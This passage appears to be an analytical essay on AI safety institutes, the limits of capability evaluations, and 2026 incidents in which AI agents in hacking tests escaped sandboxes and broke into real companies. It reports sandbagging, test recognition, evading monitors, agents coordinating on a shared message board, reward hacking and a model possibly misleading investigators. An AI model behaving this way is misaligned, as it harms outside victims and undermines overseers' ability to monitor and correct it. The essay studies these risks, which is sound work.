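Governments also need people who have worked at AI companies, because few others have built frontier models. Britain made hiring researchers from these companies a performance target for AISI. CAISI employs Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work on OpenAI's models. But this background can also be a political liability. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer reports that he was removed partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic.

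### When politicians change the mission

In 2025 Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and the US AI Safety Institute became CAISI. Two people familiar with CAISI told Transformer that after the renaming it went on testing frontier models and doing research as it had under President Biden.

Its position has nevertheless weakened. Burns's successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now also serves as acting director. Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Some critics fear the White House could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

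The center has published reports on Chinese models and still issues technical guidance, so the Associated Press's statement that it had stopped publishing its research is too broad. According to NIST, the center is asking for comments on a draft about measuring uplift, the extra ability that AI gives its users. Companies can use such guidance, but the public can't learn from it how safe a particular American model is.

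A change of government need not do this much damage. In Britain, AISI kept its target for hiring from AI companies when Keir Starmer replaced Rishi Sunak as prime minister. A politician who wanted to redirect AISI might still find it easy.

### Would governments act without experts?

Perhaps the best reply to these stories is that badly informed officials would intervene anyway and do worse. Charlie Bullock concedes in a shorter version of the argument for radical optionality (Bullock 2026) that someone might abuse new powers, but he expects companies to prefer a competent regulator if the public suddenly demands action.

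The June controls support him on one point. The government acted within three days of the models' release, using a power it already had and without waiting for its experts to settle the matter. The Pentagon also relied on existing powers. A lack of technical capacity did not hold officials back in either case, which weakens the objection that building capacity would lead the government to intervene too readily by giving it new means to do so.

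These cases give less support to the view that hiring experts is enough. CAISI had some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, and the people who made the decision could ignore it. Cases in which ignorance kept a government from acting are also much harder to find, because nothing happens for anyone to write about. Some officials probably leave AI alone because they don't feel confident enough to regulate it, and experts might give them that confidence.

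### Laws, independence and oversight

Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the US House science committee advanced a bill in June to write the center into law. The bill would raise the center's funding to $20 million, the most that a House budget rule allowed, while a broader draft would authorise $100 million. A statute would make the center harder to abolish and might help it recruit, but would not by itself make anyone heed its advice. A duty to consult the center before restricting a model, and to publish a version of its findings afterwards, would more directly address what went wrong in June.

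Some lawmakers have discussed moving the center out of the Commerce Department, whose mission of promoting economic growth can conflict with safety. The options under discussion include the Energy Department, which has supercomputers and national security experience, and the State Department, which has diplomatic expertise. The Defense Department is another option, but moving the center there would make military use of its work more likely.

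Full independence from the president may be difficult. As a reader noted in a comment on Bullock's article, the Supreme Court ruled on June 29, 2026 that the president can fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, though it had long been an independent regulator. If the commission can't stay independent of the White House, a small office inside NIST is very unlikely to.

That leaves Congress to oversee the center. Senator Budd wrote to the White House in June asking it to let the center publish, and lawmakers asked again about the missing reports in August. In October, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds called for mandatory safety standards and independent testing (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). A House caucus on AI safety launched in November with 26 founding members, 7 of them Republicans (Smalley, 2026,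 *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). Members of both parties are showing more interest than Congress used to. But in November, five months after Budd's letter, the center still had no permanent head and had not resumed its reports on American models.

The European AI Office is better protected than AISI, because the EU would have to amend the AI Act to take its powers away. But parts of the Act are hard to update. For example, it regulates models rather than the companies that make them, and it is often unclear when a modified model counts as a new one. AISI has no such legal powers. It owes much of its influence to personal ties inside government, including with an adviser to the prime minister, so a future prime minister could weaken it without changing any law.

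## What capability tests can show, and how they reassure falsely

Government testers in Britain and the United States, like developers' own safety teams, put much of their effort into capability evaluations. These tests can prove that a model can do something dangerous, but are much worse at proving that it can't. A developer that forgets this may take risks it would otherwise have avoided.

### From a threat to a decision

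*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) divides the usual evaluation process into four steps. Evaluators first list the ways a model could cause harm. They then design proxy tasks to stand in for harmful acts that nobody wants a model to carry out. Next, they try to get the model to do these tasks. If it succeeds, the developer takes some action, such as delaying release until it has dealt with the risk.

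Criminals might use a model to break into computers. One common method is to exploit a buffer overflow, a flaw that lets an attacker write data beyond the memory a program has set aside for it. CyberSecEval 2, a set of hacking tests, included tasks in which a model had to exploit such flaws. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first succeeded on only 5% of these tasks. Another team, Project Naptime, then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and check its work. With it, the model succeeded on 71% of the tasks at the first attempt, and on all of them when it could try several times.

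Suppose a developer had promised to restrict any model that scored above 50% (the threshold is invented). It would have released GPT-4 Turbo without restrictions after the first test and restricted it after the second, though the model was the same both times. The difference was in the elicitation, the effort evaluators put into bringing out everything a model can do.

### Why a negative result proves less

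A positive result, in which the model does the dangerous task, sets a lower bound on its ability. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra showed that it could take over AISI's hardest simulated network by doing so in all 12 runs. A positive result can still mislead a little. The model may have seen the answers during training, and a score of 60% on standard questions predicts about 60% on similar questions but is weaker evidence of how the model would perform in a real attack.

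A negative result doesn't set an upper bound in the same way, because the model may have failed for reasons that won't apply later. To conclude from it that a model is safe, Barnett and Thiergart argue, one has to assume several things:

- **The evaluators know every relevant route to harm.** If they test for help with known kinds of software flaw, they learn nothing about a kind that nobody has thought of.
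- **The proxy tasks are necessary for the harm.** A model that can't do the proxy must also be unable to do the real thing. If there is another way to cause the harm, failing the proxy proves little.
- **Elicitation was adequate.** Nobody will get much more out of the model later with better tools or further training.
- **The forecast holds until the next test.** Some weaker ability has to appear first as a warning, early enough for evaluators to notice it before the dangerous one arrives.

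The last of these depends partly on timing. Suppose a warning sign appears two months before the dangerous ability, and the developer tests every six months. If the warning sign is equally likely to appear at any point between tests, the chance that a test catches it in time is one in three. If AI speeds up research and the gap shrinks to one month, the chance falls to one in six. The warning sign and the ability could also arrive together, for instance because one improvement in training produced both. In that case, more frequent testing wouldn't help.

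Barnett and Thiergart think developers could in principle justify these assumptions for misuse by people, since evaluators only have to be better than the attackers. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* gives the example of 100 full-time contractors trying to misuse a model. The contractors are probably more numerous and more skilled than terrorists who act alone, so if they fail, those terrorists probably will too. The same team may be much less capable than a state. Evaluators can also work with versions of a model that have no safety training, but this advantage disappears if someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them. Preventing theft therefore makes tests more informative, a benefit that people arguing for weight security usually leave out.

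An AI system acting on its own is a harder case because it might find routes that no human would think of, or use abilities that its evaluators failed to bring out. Barnett and Thiergart currently see no way to justify the assumptions for such a system.

A short calculation, with invented numbers, shows what a negative result is worth if the assumptions hold only partly. Suppose that before the test there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, that the test misses 40% of dangerous models, and that it never raises a false alarm. Then

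P(dangerous | negative result) = (0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 9%.

The test has cut the estimated risk by about half, which is useful but far from conclusive. A second test that independently misses 40% would lower the estimate from about 9% to about 4%. But if the second test uses the same proxy tasks and elicitation as the first, it will tend to miss the same models, and the estimate will stay close to 9%.

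### Models that recognise tests or hold back

The calculation uses a fixed miss rate, but the rate may rise with the model's ability, because a capable model could recognise that it is being tested and underperform on purpose. Researchers call this sandbagging. If sandbagging raised the miss rate to 90%, a negative result would lower the 20% risk only to about 18%.

Redwood Research suggests some ways to detect sandbagging. A model that holds back may fall below the trend set by earlier models, or fail easy problems while solving harder ones. The odd results may stand out if it holds back on only a few tasks, and if it holds back on many, ordinary training to improve the model will probably remove the habit. These checks work best when evaluators know roughly what score to expect. Nobody knows how good a model should be at fooling a probe that monitors its internal workings, so a deliberately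 poor score on that task might look normal.

Evaluators can also train the model on dangerous tasks to bring out its full ability, but this has limits too. Suppose they have ten such tasks and train on five, then test on the other five. A model that holds back only on one especially important task, such as secretly cooperating with another AI, might never be trained on that task. Human graders may also be unable to tell a superhuman model's best work from slightly worse work.

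The Redwood post argued that targeted sandbagging was unlikely because models of the time could barely reason about deceiving their testers. That argument has weakened. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* on its own models lists among its limitations that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. For *Loss of Oversight*, a report AISI published in May, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts on how AI systems might become harder to audit before release and to monitor afterwards.

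AISI has since tracked several of the properties that make models possible to monitor. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of them were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. For example, models used to write out their reasoning when a problem was hard, so a person or another AI could read it. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra needed no written working to solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was on problems that would take about 6 minutes. Holding back on a test probably takes less thought than that, so evaluators can no longer count on finding a written trace of it.

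Recent models are also better at leaving something out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions and gave no figure for how often it happens in ordinary use.

In another AISI experiment, models tried to escape from a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what they can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all escapes that needed the most complicated steps. 凤凰网 also reports that models sometimes behaved differently depending on whether anyone was monitoring them.

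These findings don't prove that any model has hidden a dangerous ability from its testers, but they remove some of the reasons to be confident that a model isn't holding back. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) still calls monitoring a core way to stop an agent before it causes harm.

Test recognition doesn't always make a model look safer than it is, because a model that thinks it is in a test may behave worse than it would elsewhere. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which evaluators told Claude models that they were in a simulation, and the models broke into real systems.

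### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's August report considers whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe because their aims differ from their developers'. One of its main claims is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities to do harm unnoticed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report, notes that the company raised its rating of the risk of such a catastrophe from "very low" to "low".

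In October, evaluators at METR reviewed that part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk had been low in July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to safeguards or alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

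The agreement is therefore less comforting than it sounds. It depends mostly on what the models could not do, and tests are least able to support that kind of conclusion. It also goes out of date quickly. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, the model in AISI's sandbox experiment, about four months after the date the report covers. AISI's results don't contradict METR, because AISI measured something narrower than catastrophic risk. But a judgment that relied on limited ability in July needs checking again for each new model.

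METR had similar doubts about AI that automates AI research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. This was hard to judge partly because Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish a good model from a much better one. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, likewise warn that these abilities are getting harder to measure. A saturated test gives no reassurance, and it also can't show how far past a threshold a model has gone.

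### When a negative result does harm

A misleading test does harm only if a developer believes the result and drops a precaution that mattered because of it. If the developer would have released the model with the same safeguards anyway, a false negative may waste money but doesn't add to the danger.

The earlier calculation can be extended to show how much carelessness would cancel the benefit. Let m be the share of dangerous models that the test misses, and suppose the developer makes every model it catches harmless. After a negative result it relaxes, which multiplies the expected harm from each missed model by k. Compared with no testing, the test makes things worse if

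m × k > 1.

The table keeps the 20% prior and again assumes no false alarms.

| Dangerous models missed | Chance that a model with a negative result is dangerous | k at which testing does net harm |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | Above 10 |
| 40% | 9% | Above 2.5 |
| 70% | 15% | Above 1.4 |
| 90% | 18% | Above 1.1 |

A fairly good test can do more good than harm even if it makes the developer very overconfident, but a poor one does net harm if it makes the developer even slightly careless. The benefit also shrinks if developers ignore bad results. If the developer acts on only half of the dangerous models it catches, the limit for a test that misses 40% falls from 2.5 to 1.75.

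Some evidence suggests that companies do act on bad test results. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a reply from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to a critic, Nathan Calvin. Amodei says the company put very strong biological safeguards on its models because of "concerning results in bio uplift trials", and he counts this among the safety measures that cost Anthropic the most commercially. He was defending the company's record, but the safeguards do exist, and they also block some legitimate users. Anthropic had also changed its defences after government testers found weaknesses in them.

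The right decision may still fail in practice. The blog post on the August report says that Anthropic had disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests. The gap led Anthropic to raise its assessment of chemical and biological risk. Capability tests would not have revealed it, because they measure the model and not the filters around it.

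A developer can also keep its tests but weaken what follows from the results. Anthropic's August report lists updated thresholds for two dangers, automated AI research and new biological or chemical weapons. These aren't necessarily looser, since a company whose tests have saturated has a good reason to write new thresholds. A threshold has been loosened if a model that would have crossed the old one doesn't cross the new one. METR's finding makes this comparison especially important for automated research.

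Anthropic has weakened the consequences of a bad test result. The third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets its rules for handling more capable models, dropped the company's unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Calvin includes the new version in his list of complaints, while Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. A test has less force when the developer can decide afterwards what the result requires, though a company may well need that flexibility if its rivals won't stop.

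Companies seldom announce the precautions they decided against, so cases in which a false negative made a company less careful would be hard to find even if they were common. The value of an imperfect test also depends on what companies would do without it. They have strong commercial reasons to release their models, so most would probably release them untested rather than wait. An imperfect test looks beneficial compared with that. It looks worse compared with a law against releasing any model without proof that it is safe, because a weak test could then become the accepted proof.

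### Numbers that hide a guess

Early critics worried that tests would give vague judgments unearned authority. Richard_Ngo (2024), *Twitter thread on AI safety evals*, argues that forecasts of AI risk involve so many adjustable assumptions that a forecaster can get almost any answer, and that they end up "laundering vibes into credible-sounding headline numbers". Ngo feared that safety evaluations would do the same, and proposed that a good one should be scientifically rigorous, track progress over a wide range of ability, focus on clearly worrying skills, and prompt a useful response.

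GPT-4 Turbo's scores of 5% and 100% were both accurate, so someone could have quoted the first to call the model harmless or the second to alarm people. Simple tests with few arbitrary choices leave less room for this kind of selective quoting, which is why Ngo prefers them.

Ngo also expected demonstrations and alarming incidents to drive action better than evaluations would, and events have partly supported this. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents of model misbehavior. But some of those incidents happened during tests, so incidents and evaluations aren't entirely separate.

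Barnett and Thiergart accept nearly all the criticisms of testing and still want developers to test. But they say nobody should use a negative result to argue that a model is safe without justifying the assumptions behind it. Developers would have to publish those assumptions for outside experts to review. If the assumptions for a high-risk system didn't hold up, development would stop. Since Barnett and Thiergart believe that nobody can yet justify them for systems that act on their own, their rule could halt much of frontier development at once. People who oppose a halt can still adopt the publication requirement, which would make a false negative less likely to mislead anyone.

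Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, goes further and asks for the underlying evidence. She argues that outsiders can't simply verify a company's safety claims, because the science of losing control of AI is so young that the claims are too vague to be clearly true or false. If evaluators publish what they found and how they found it, readers can form their own opinions and notice when an evaluator has been too friendly.

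### Who lets the evaluators in

An evaluator can publish only what it has seen and is free to report. METR's October review relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the risk report, and Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed only minor points after the company commented, but the veto may have made METR somewhat more tactful from the start.

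That month, Anthropic announced better terms. It gave six METR staff almost the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk team, and it cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, as 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. METR used this greater access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

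That may be a legitimate reason, and METR could at least disclose that the redactions mattered. But readers still have to trust METR's judgment on the points where Cotra wanted them to be able to check it.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that this trust is misplaced because METR has too few staff, too little independence, and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges writes that METR would probably have to withdraw under the standards for financial auditors. The post appeared a month before the new terms, which address part of the complaint about authority but not the social ties.

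Funding can put pressure on evaluators, as access can. A company that pays for its own tests can hire someone more lenient next time. The Federation of American Scientists' proposal for independent funding would remove that option. Working with several companies could also help, because no single company could then end an evaluator's work by withdrawing. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot that led to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

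Even dependent evaluators have had some effect. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected the company to revise the public version. Outside scrutiny also helped correct a false negative. When Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test transcripts for break-ins like those described above, it found three and missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. It noticed the missing set in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR.

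## How testing can speed up AI or cause harm itself

Even an accurate test of a dangerous ability can make things worse. It may help developers build more capable models, and in several tests in 2026, AI models broke into real companies' systems.

### What developers learn from a test

A test that shows where a model fails also shows its developer what to improve. Elicitation methods can also end up in products. The scaffolding that raised GPT-4 Turbo's hacking score is the kind of software companies build into agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

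How much a test speeds up AI probably depends on what it measures. Few customers want a model that is better at designing biological weapons, so companies have little commercial reason to raise their scores on a test of that ability. But every developer wants a model that can do AI research. The largest companies already test for this internally, so the public may learn more from an outside test than they do. A smaller company without a good internal test could learn a lot from it.

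Outsiders can't easily tell whether companies train on safety tests, because companies seldom publish their training data. Open-weight models lag further behind closed ones on private tests than on public ones, which is indirect evidence that some developers tune their models to public tests in general.

Evaluators can protect a test by keeping it secret. According to the programmer Simon Willison, the paper describing ExploitGym, a hacking test for AI agents, came out in May 2026. By July, OpenAI's agents had read the paper and its published code and worked out how to produce correct answers without solving the tasks. Secrecy would have prevented this only until the test leaked. In the same episode, some agents copied private test data into a public dataset.

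Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find faults in a test. An estimated 30% to 40% of ExploitGym's targets are impossible to break into in the intended way. If the tasks are secret, an outsider who sees a low score can't tell whether the model was weak or the tasks were broken. Evaluators could publish a sample and let an independent body hold the rest, but the public would have to trust that body.

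### Christiano's case for sharing results

Christiano (2023) argued in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* that evaluators should publish what they learn even if this speeds up AI somewhat. He had in mind test tasks, results, descriptions of what agents do well or badly, and small improvements in agent design that are hard to separate from the results. Christiano, now at CAISI, wrote the post at the request of ARC Evals, the team that later became METR.

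Christiano saw two ways that publishing could speed up progress. People who had underestimated the models might invest more, and researchers who understood the models' weaknesses might work more effectively. But he thought that faster progress now would partly slow progress later. Companies were spending billions of dollars on larger language models. If they spent only millions on turning those models into agents, they would leave many cheap improvements unmade, then rush to make them once agents looked profitable. Making some of those improvements early would leave fewer for later. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would slow it by half a day later, and was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9 days.

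He also thought that later days were worth more. Safety researchers can then study failures that closely resemble the ones they fear, and governments react mostly to what AI can already do. For technical work, Christiano guessed that a day when AI is very powerful would be worth about two days in 2023, and often much more. If one day's speed-up gives back c days, each worth v of today's, the net gain in useful time is

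c × v − 1.

Christiano's guesses of c = 0.5 and v = 2 give a net effect of zero. If none of the time comes back (c = 0), the speed-up loses a full day whatever v is. With c = 0.9 and v still at 2, it gains 0.8 days. He was ambivalent about the result and still called extra investment in AI harmful, though much less so than people might expect.

To Christiano, the benefits of knowing what models can do seemed much larger. A developer who underestimates a model won't protect it properly, and even a cautious one may wrongly assume that its model can't tell a test from real use. Unless there is a major accident, evidence of dangerous abilities will also be one of the main reasons governments act. Christiano thought that realistic improvements in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent. In what he called a wild guess, he put the benefits of sharing information at five to ten times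 the harms.

One of Christiano's reasons was that the people pushing AI forward fastest already know what models can do, so publication mostly informs everyone else. They also find many ideas without help. Within two months of GPT-3's release, several people had independently discovered the trick of having the model write out its reasoning. ARC Evals was more cautious, leaving out the transcripts and the details of the agents when it described its tests of GPT-4 and Claude that summer.

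### Doubts about the argument

Christiano was less sure about deliberately making agents better. He thought agents were an unusually safe way to build powerful AI because they work in steps that people can read, and he tentatively guessed that improving them did more good than harm. But he strongly discouraged anyone from doing it as safety work, since companies would look for the same improvements anyway.

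Christiano also thought that agents might become as useful as people before they showed serious reward hacking (earning a high score by cheating). The break-ins of 2026 count against that expectation. But by then companies were training agents heavily on results, and he had warned that most of the danger lay in this kind of training.

Other safety researchers thought the argument about later slowdowns was dangerous, because a company could use it to justify getting every possible ability out of its models today. They doubted that AI had to develop along its current path. If an early success commits the field to one approach, as they thought GPT-2 and GPT-3 had done, speeding up that approach may not slow progress later. They also worried that warnings about AI's power had drawn people into building it.

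The slowdown argument has probably weakened since 2023. It works best in neglected areas, by Christiano's own reasoning, and companies now invest heavily in agents. Also, if dangerous systems are close, an extra day now is worth nearly as much as an extra day later. But heavy investment also limits the harm from publishing, because a few test results add little to the work of thousands of company researchers. Publishing results still looks worthwhile, but there is less reason to release a working agent, since an evaluator can describe how much effort went into a test without sharing the software.

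### Break-ins during hacking tests

Nobody has measured how much testing speeds up AI, but direct harm from tests is easier to document. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, with their usual refusals reduced so that the test would show their full ability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got out of their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data.

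The agents were looking for ways to score well on ExploitGym. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents meant to work separately had found a shared message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruder had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but that there was no sign of tampering with public models. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in late July that the agents had also used four accounts on other services. The agents took control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters as well. OpenAI said that its customers' data was not affected.

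Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, stopped it, and published its account on July 16 without knowing whose AI was responsible. OpenAI's own security alert came on July 19. The company made the connection the next day and told Hugging Face and the public on July 21. One OpenAI team had already seen an agent using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't grasp the significance of this observation, and the tests resumed.

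OpenAI found more cases as it went through its records. By late September it had notified dozens of third parties, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). In some cases, agents had posted unwanted material on other organisations' websites.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own test records, which is how it found the break-ins mentioned earlier. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the damage from the first three:

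- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that happened to share its name with the test's fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems, one of which gave the model a way into a security company.
- An unreleased research model broke into a company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

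Neither of the two victims Anthropic had reached by July 30 had noticed anything. The research model may have stopped by luck, because when Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the test, it usually continued the attack. The fourth incident, from January, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

Meta and Google have confirmed that their models also entered real companies' systems during tests. OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) lists Meta alongside OpenAI and Anthropic, and mentions an investigation by Alabama. Britain's AISI reported a somewhat different case in August. It had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

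OpenAI and Anthropic then suspended some of their work. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results, on its newest models intended for release. In late August its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI now requires monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in such training or in tests. Staff who receive a severe alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes new practices for outside testers and a filter that blocks attempts to leave a test environment before they take effect.

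### Did testing create the danger or reveal it?

There is a good case for blaming the tests. OpenAI left off the safeguards that protect its customers and launched tens of thousands of agents, many of them on tasks they could not solve. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and before the incident there were 198 that none of OpenAI's models had solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could make a model over a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure during the test.

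OpenAI also never meant to release the main model, a research system, so the public might never have encountered it. The blogger thezvi, in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, called the episode "a colossal failure of supervision and procedure", in addition to the model's misalignment. Anthropic's tests had similar faults. Claude's instructions wrongly stated that it had no internet access, and the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three main incidents.

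However, OpenAI's agents had started leaving messages for each other during training in May, before the July test. The company found that one training run had reinforced increasingly elaborate cheating. About 5% of the agents in the attack were running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released. The test therefore exposed a tendency that existed in a product, though the product's safeguards normally held it back. OpenAI expects open-source models to have similar abilities soon, and the people who run those models can switch the safeguards off.

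*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, by one of the outside investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one. Barry (2026), in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, was less surprised by the ability, because expert assessments and hacking benchmarks had suggested that models could do this. The models' willingness to do it was probably the more useful discovery. Anthropic's pre-release checks had not led it to expect misbehaviour this severe.

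A simple comparison shows what the favourable reading requires. Let h be the harm done during the test, D the harm the same behaviour would do after release, and r the amount by which the lesson lowers the chance of that later harm. The incident was worth its cost if

r × D > h.

If the later harm would be 20 times as large as the harm from the test, the lesson has to lower the probability of the later harm by more than five percentage points to outweigh the harm from the test. Hugging Face could replace its credentials and rebuild its servers, but a test of a much more capable model could do as much harm as the later event, and then there would be no advantage in finding out early. Even when the expected benefit is larger than the harm, the harm falls on outsiders who never agreed to take part in the test.

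### What isolation and outside review would have to achieve

Isolation has to keep h small even when the model being tested is better at hacking than any before it. Anthropic now asks outside testers to have each model try to escape first, under close supervision and preferably inside a second closed environment. It also asks them to check that every task is solvable, because an agent with an impossible task tends to look for other ways to finish it. A single mistake must not be enough to let a model out, but Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment.

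Someone also has to notice an escape in time to stop it. OpenAI calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. But a model's reasoning can mislead a monitor that reads it. One of Anthropic's new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to misclassify the environment as simulated. Testers can add all these protections and still keep the model's refusals turned off, as the test requires. The protections may make a test less realistic, though, if it works best with internet access.

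For r to be large, developers have to find the cause and fix it in later models. Anthropic has made some progress. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, so nobody knows how well the improvement would carry over to real systems.

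Outside reviewers need to be able to check what caused an incident and whether the fix works, but the first reviewers of the OpenAI incident could not check either. Wijk and colleagues had six days at the company. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, and the agreed questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether the agents would have done something worse, or whether the planned fixes would work. They also couldn't run the main model, because OpenAI had blocked access to it after the attack, even for its own researchers. There was so much material that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of it. That model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it was misleading them about what happened.

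METR wants future investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Its agreement with Anthropic to investigate the four Claude incidents comes closer to this. The investigation lasts at least eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information, but it exists only because Anthropic agreed to it. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* wanted neutral investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as plane crash investigators, and suggested requiring this by law for sufficiently severe incidents if companies won't grant it voluntarily.

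## Recruiting and training people for AI safety

Government testing institutes, outside evaluators and company security teams all need people who understand frontier AI and take its dangers seriously. Field-building means finding such people, training them and helping them get started. Bostrom trusted it because people can change direction. But they can also take their skills to a company racing to build more powerful AI. One of the sharpest critics of field-building had worked in it for almost a decade.

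### From a student group to a job

Many people first learn about AI safety at university. In autumn 2025, the nonprofit Kairos supported 65 organisers of AI safety groups at 51 universities. Others start with an online course. The largest provider, BlueDot Impact, has reached more than 7,000 people, according to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide by the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours.

Would-be researchers then usually apply for a fellowship. At MATS, one of the best-known programmes, fellows spend 10 to 12 weeks on a project under a mentor from a developer, a nonprofit or a government institute. The autumn 2026 fellowship pays $5,000 a month, provides another $8,000 a month for computing power, and covers housing, meals and travel (MATS 2026). Promising fellows can apply for another 6 to 12 months of funding, and MATS has recently accepted about 80% of those who applied.

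Getting into MATS is much harder. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 round, and about 120 received offers. Language models graded the applications, and only about 600 applicants reached the mentors who made the final choice, according to MATS's analysis of its own selection process.

After a fellowship, people look for a job, start an organisation or live on grants. BlueDot now offers up to $200,000 to people switching to full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity. In September 2026 it took over part of this grantmaking from Coefficient Giving, which funds much of the recruiting and training in the field. *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (2026), by Asya Bergal, a member of Coefficient's team for this work, reports that the team gave away more than $150 million in 2025. MATS, BlueDot and 80,000 Hours are all Coefficient grantees, so most of the people who publish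 evidence about field-building have a stake in what it shows.

### How many people, and how much money

In 2017 a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI. By 2025 there were the equivalent of about 600 full-time technical researchers and 500 people in other roles, according to *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). The same analyst's figures for 2022 were 300 and 100.

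These estimates are rough. 80,000 Hours says that nearly 1,000 of the people BlueDot has reached now have full-time AI safety jobs. That would be almost everyone in the field in 2025. The field has probably grown since, and the two sources may count different jobs.

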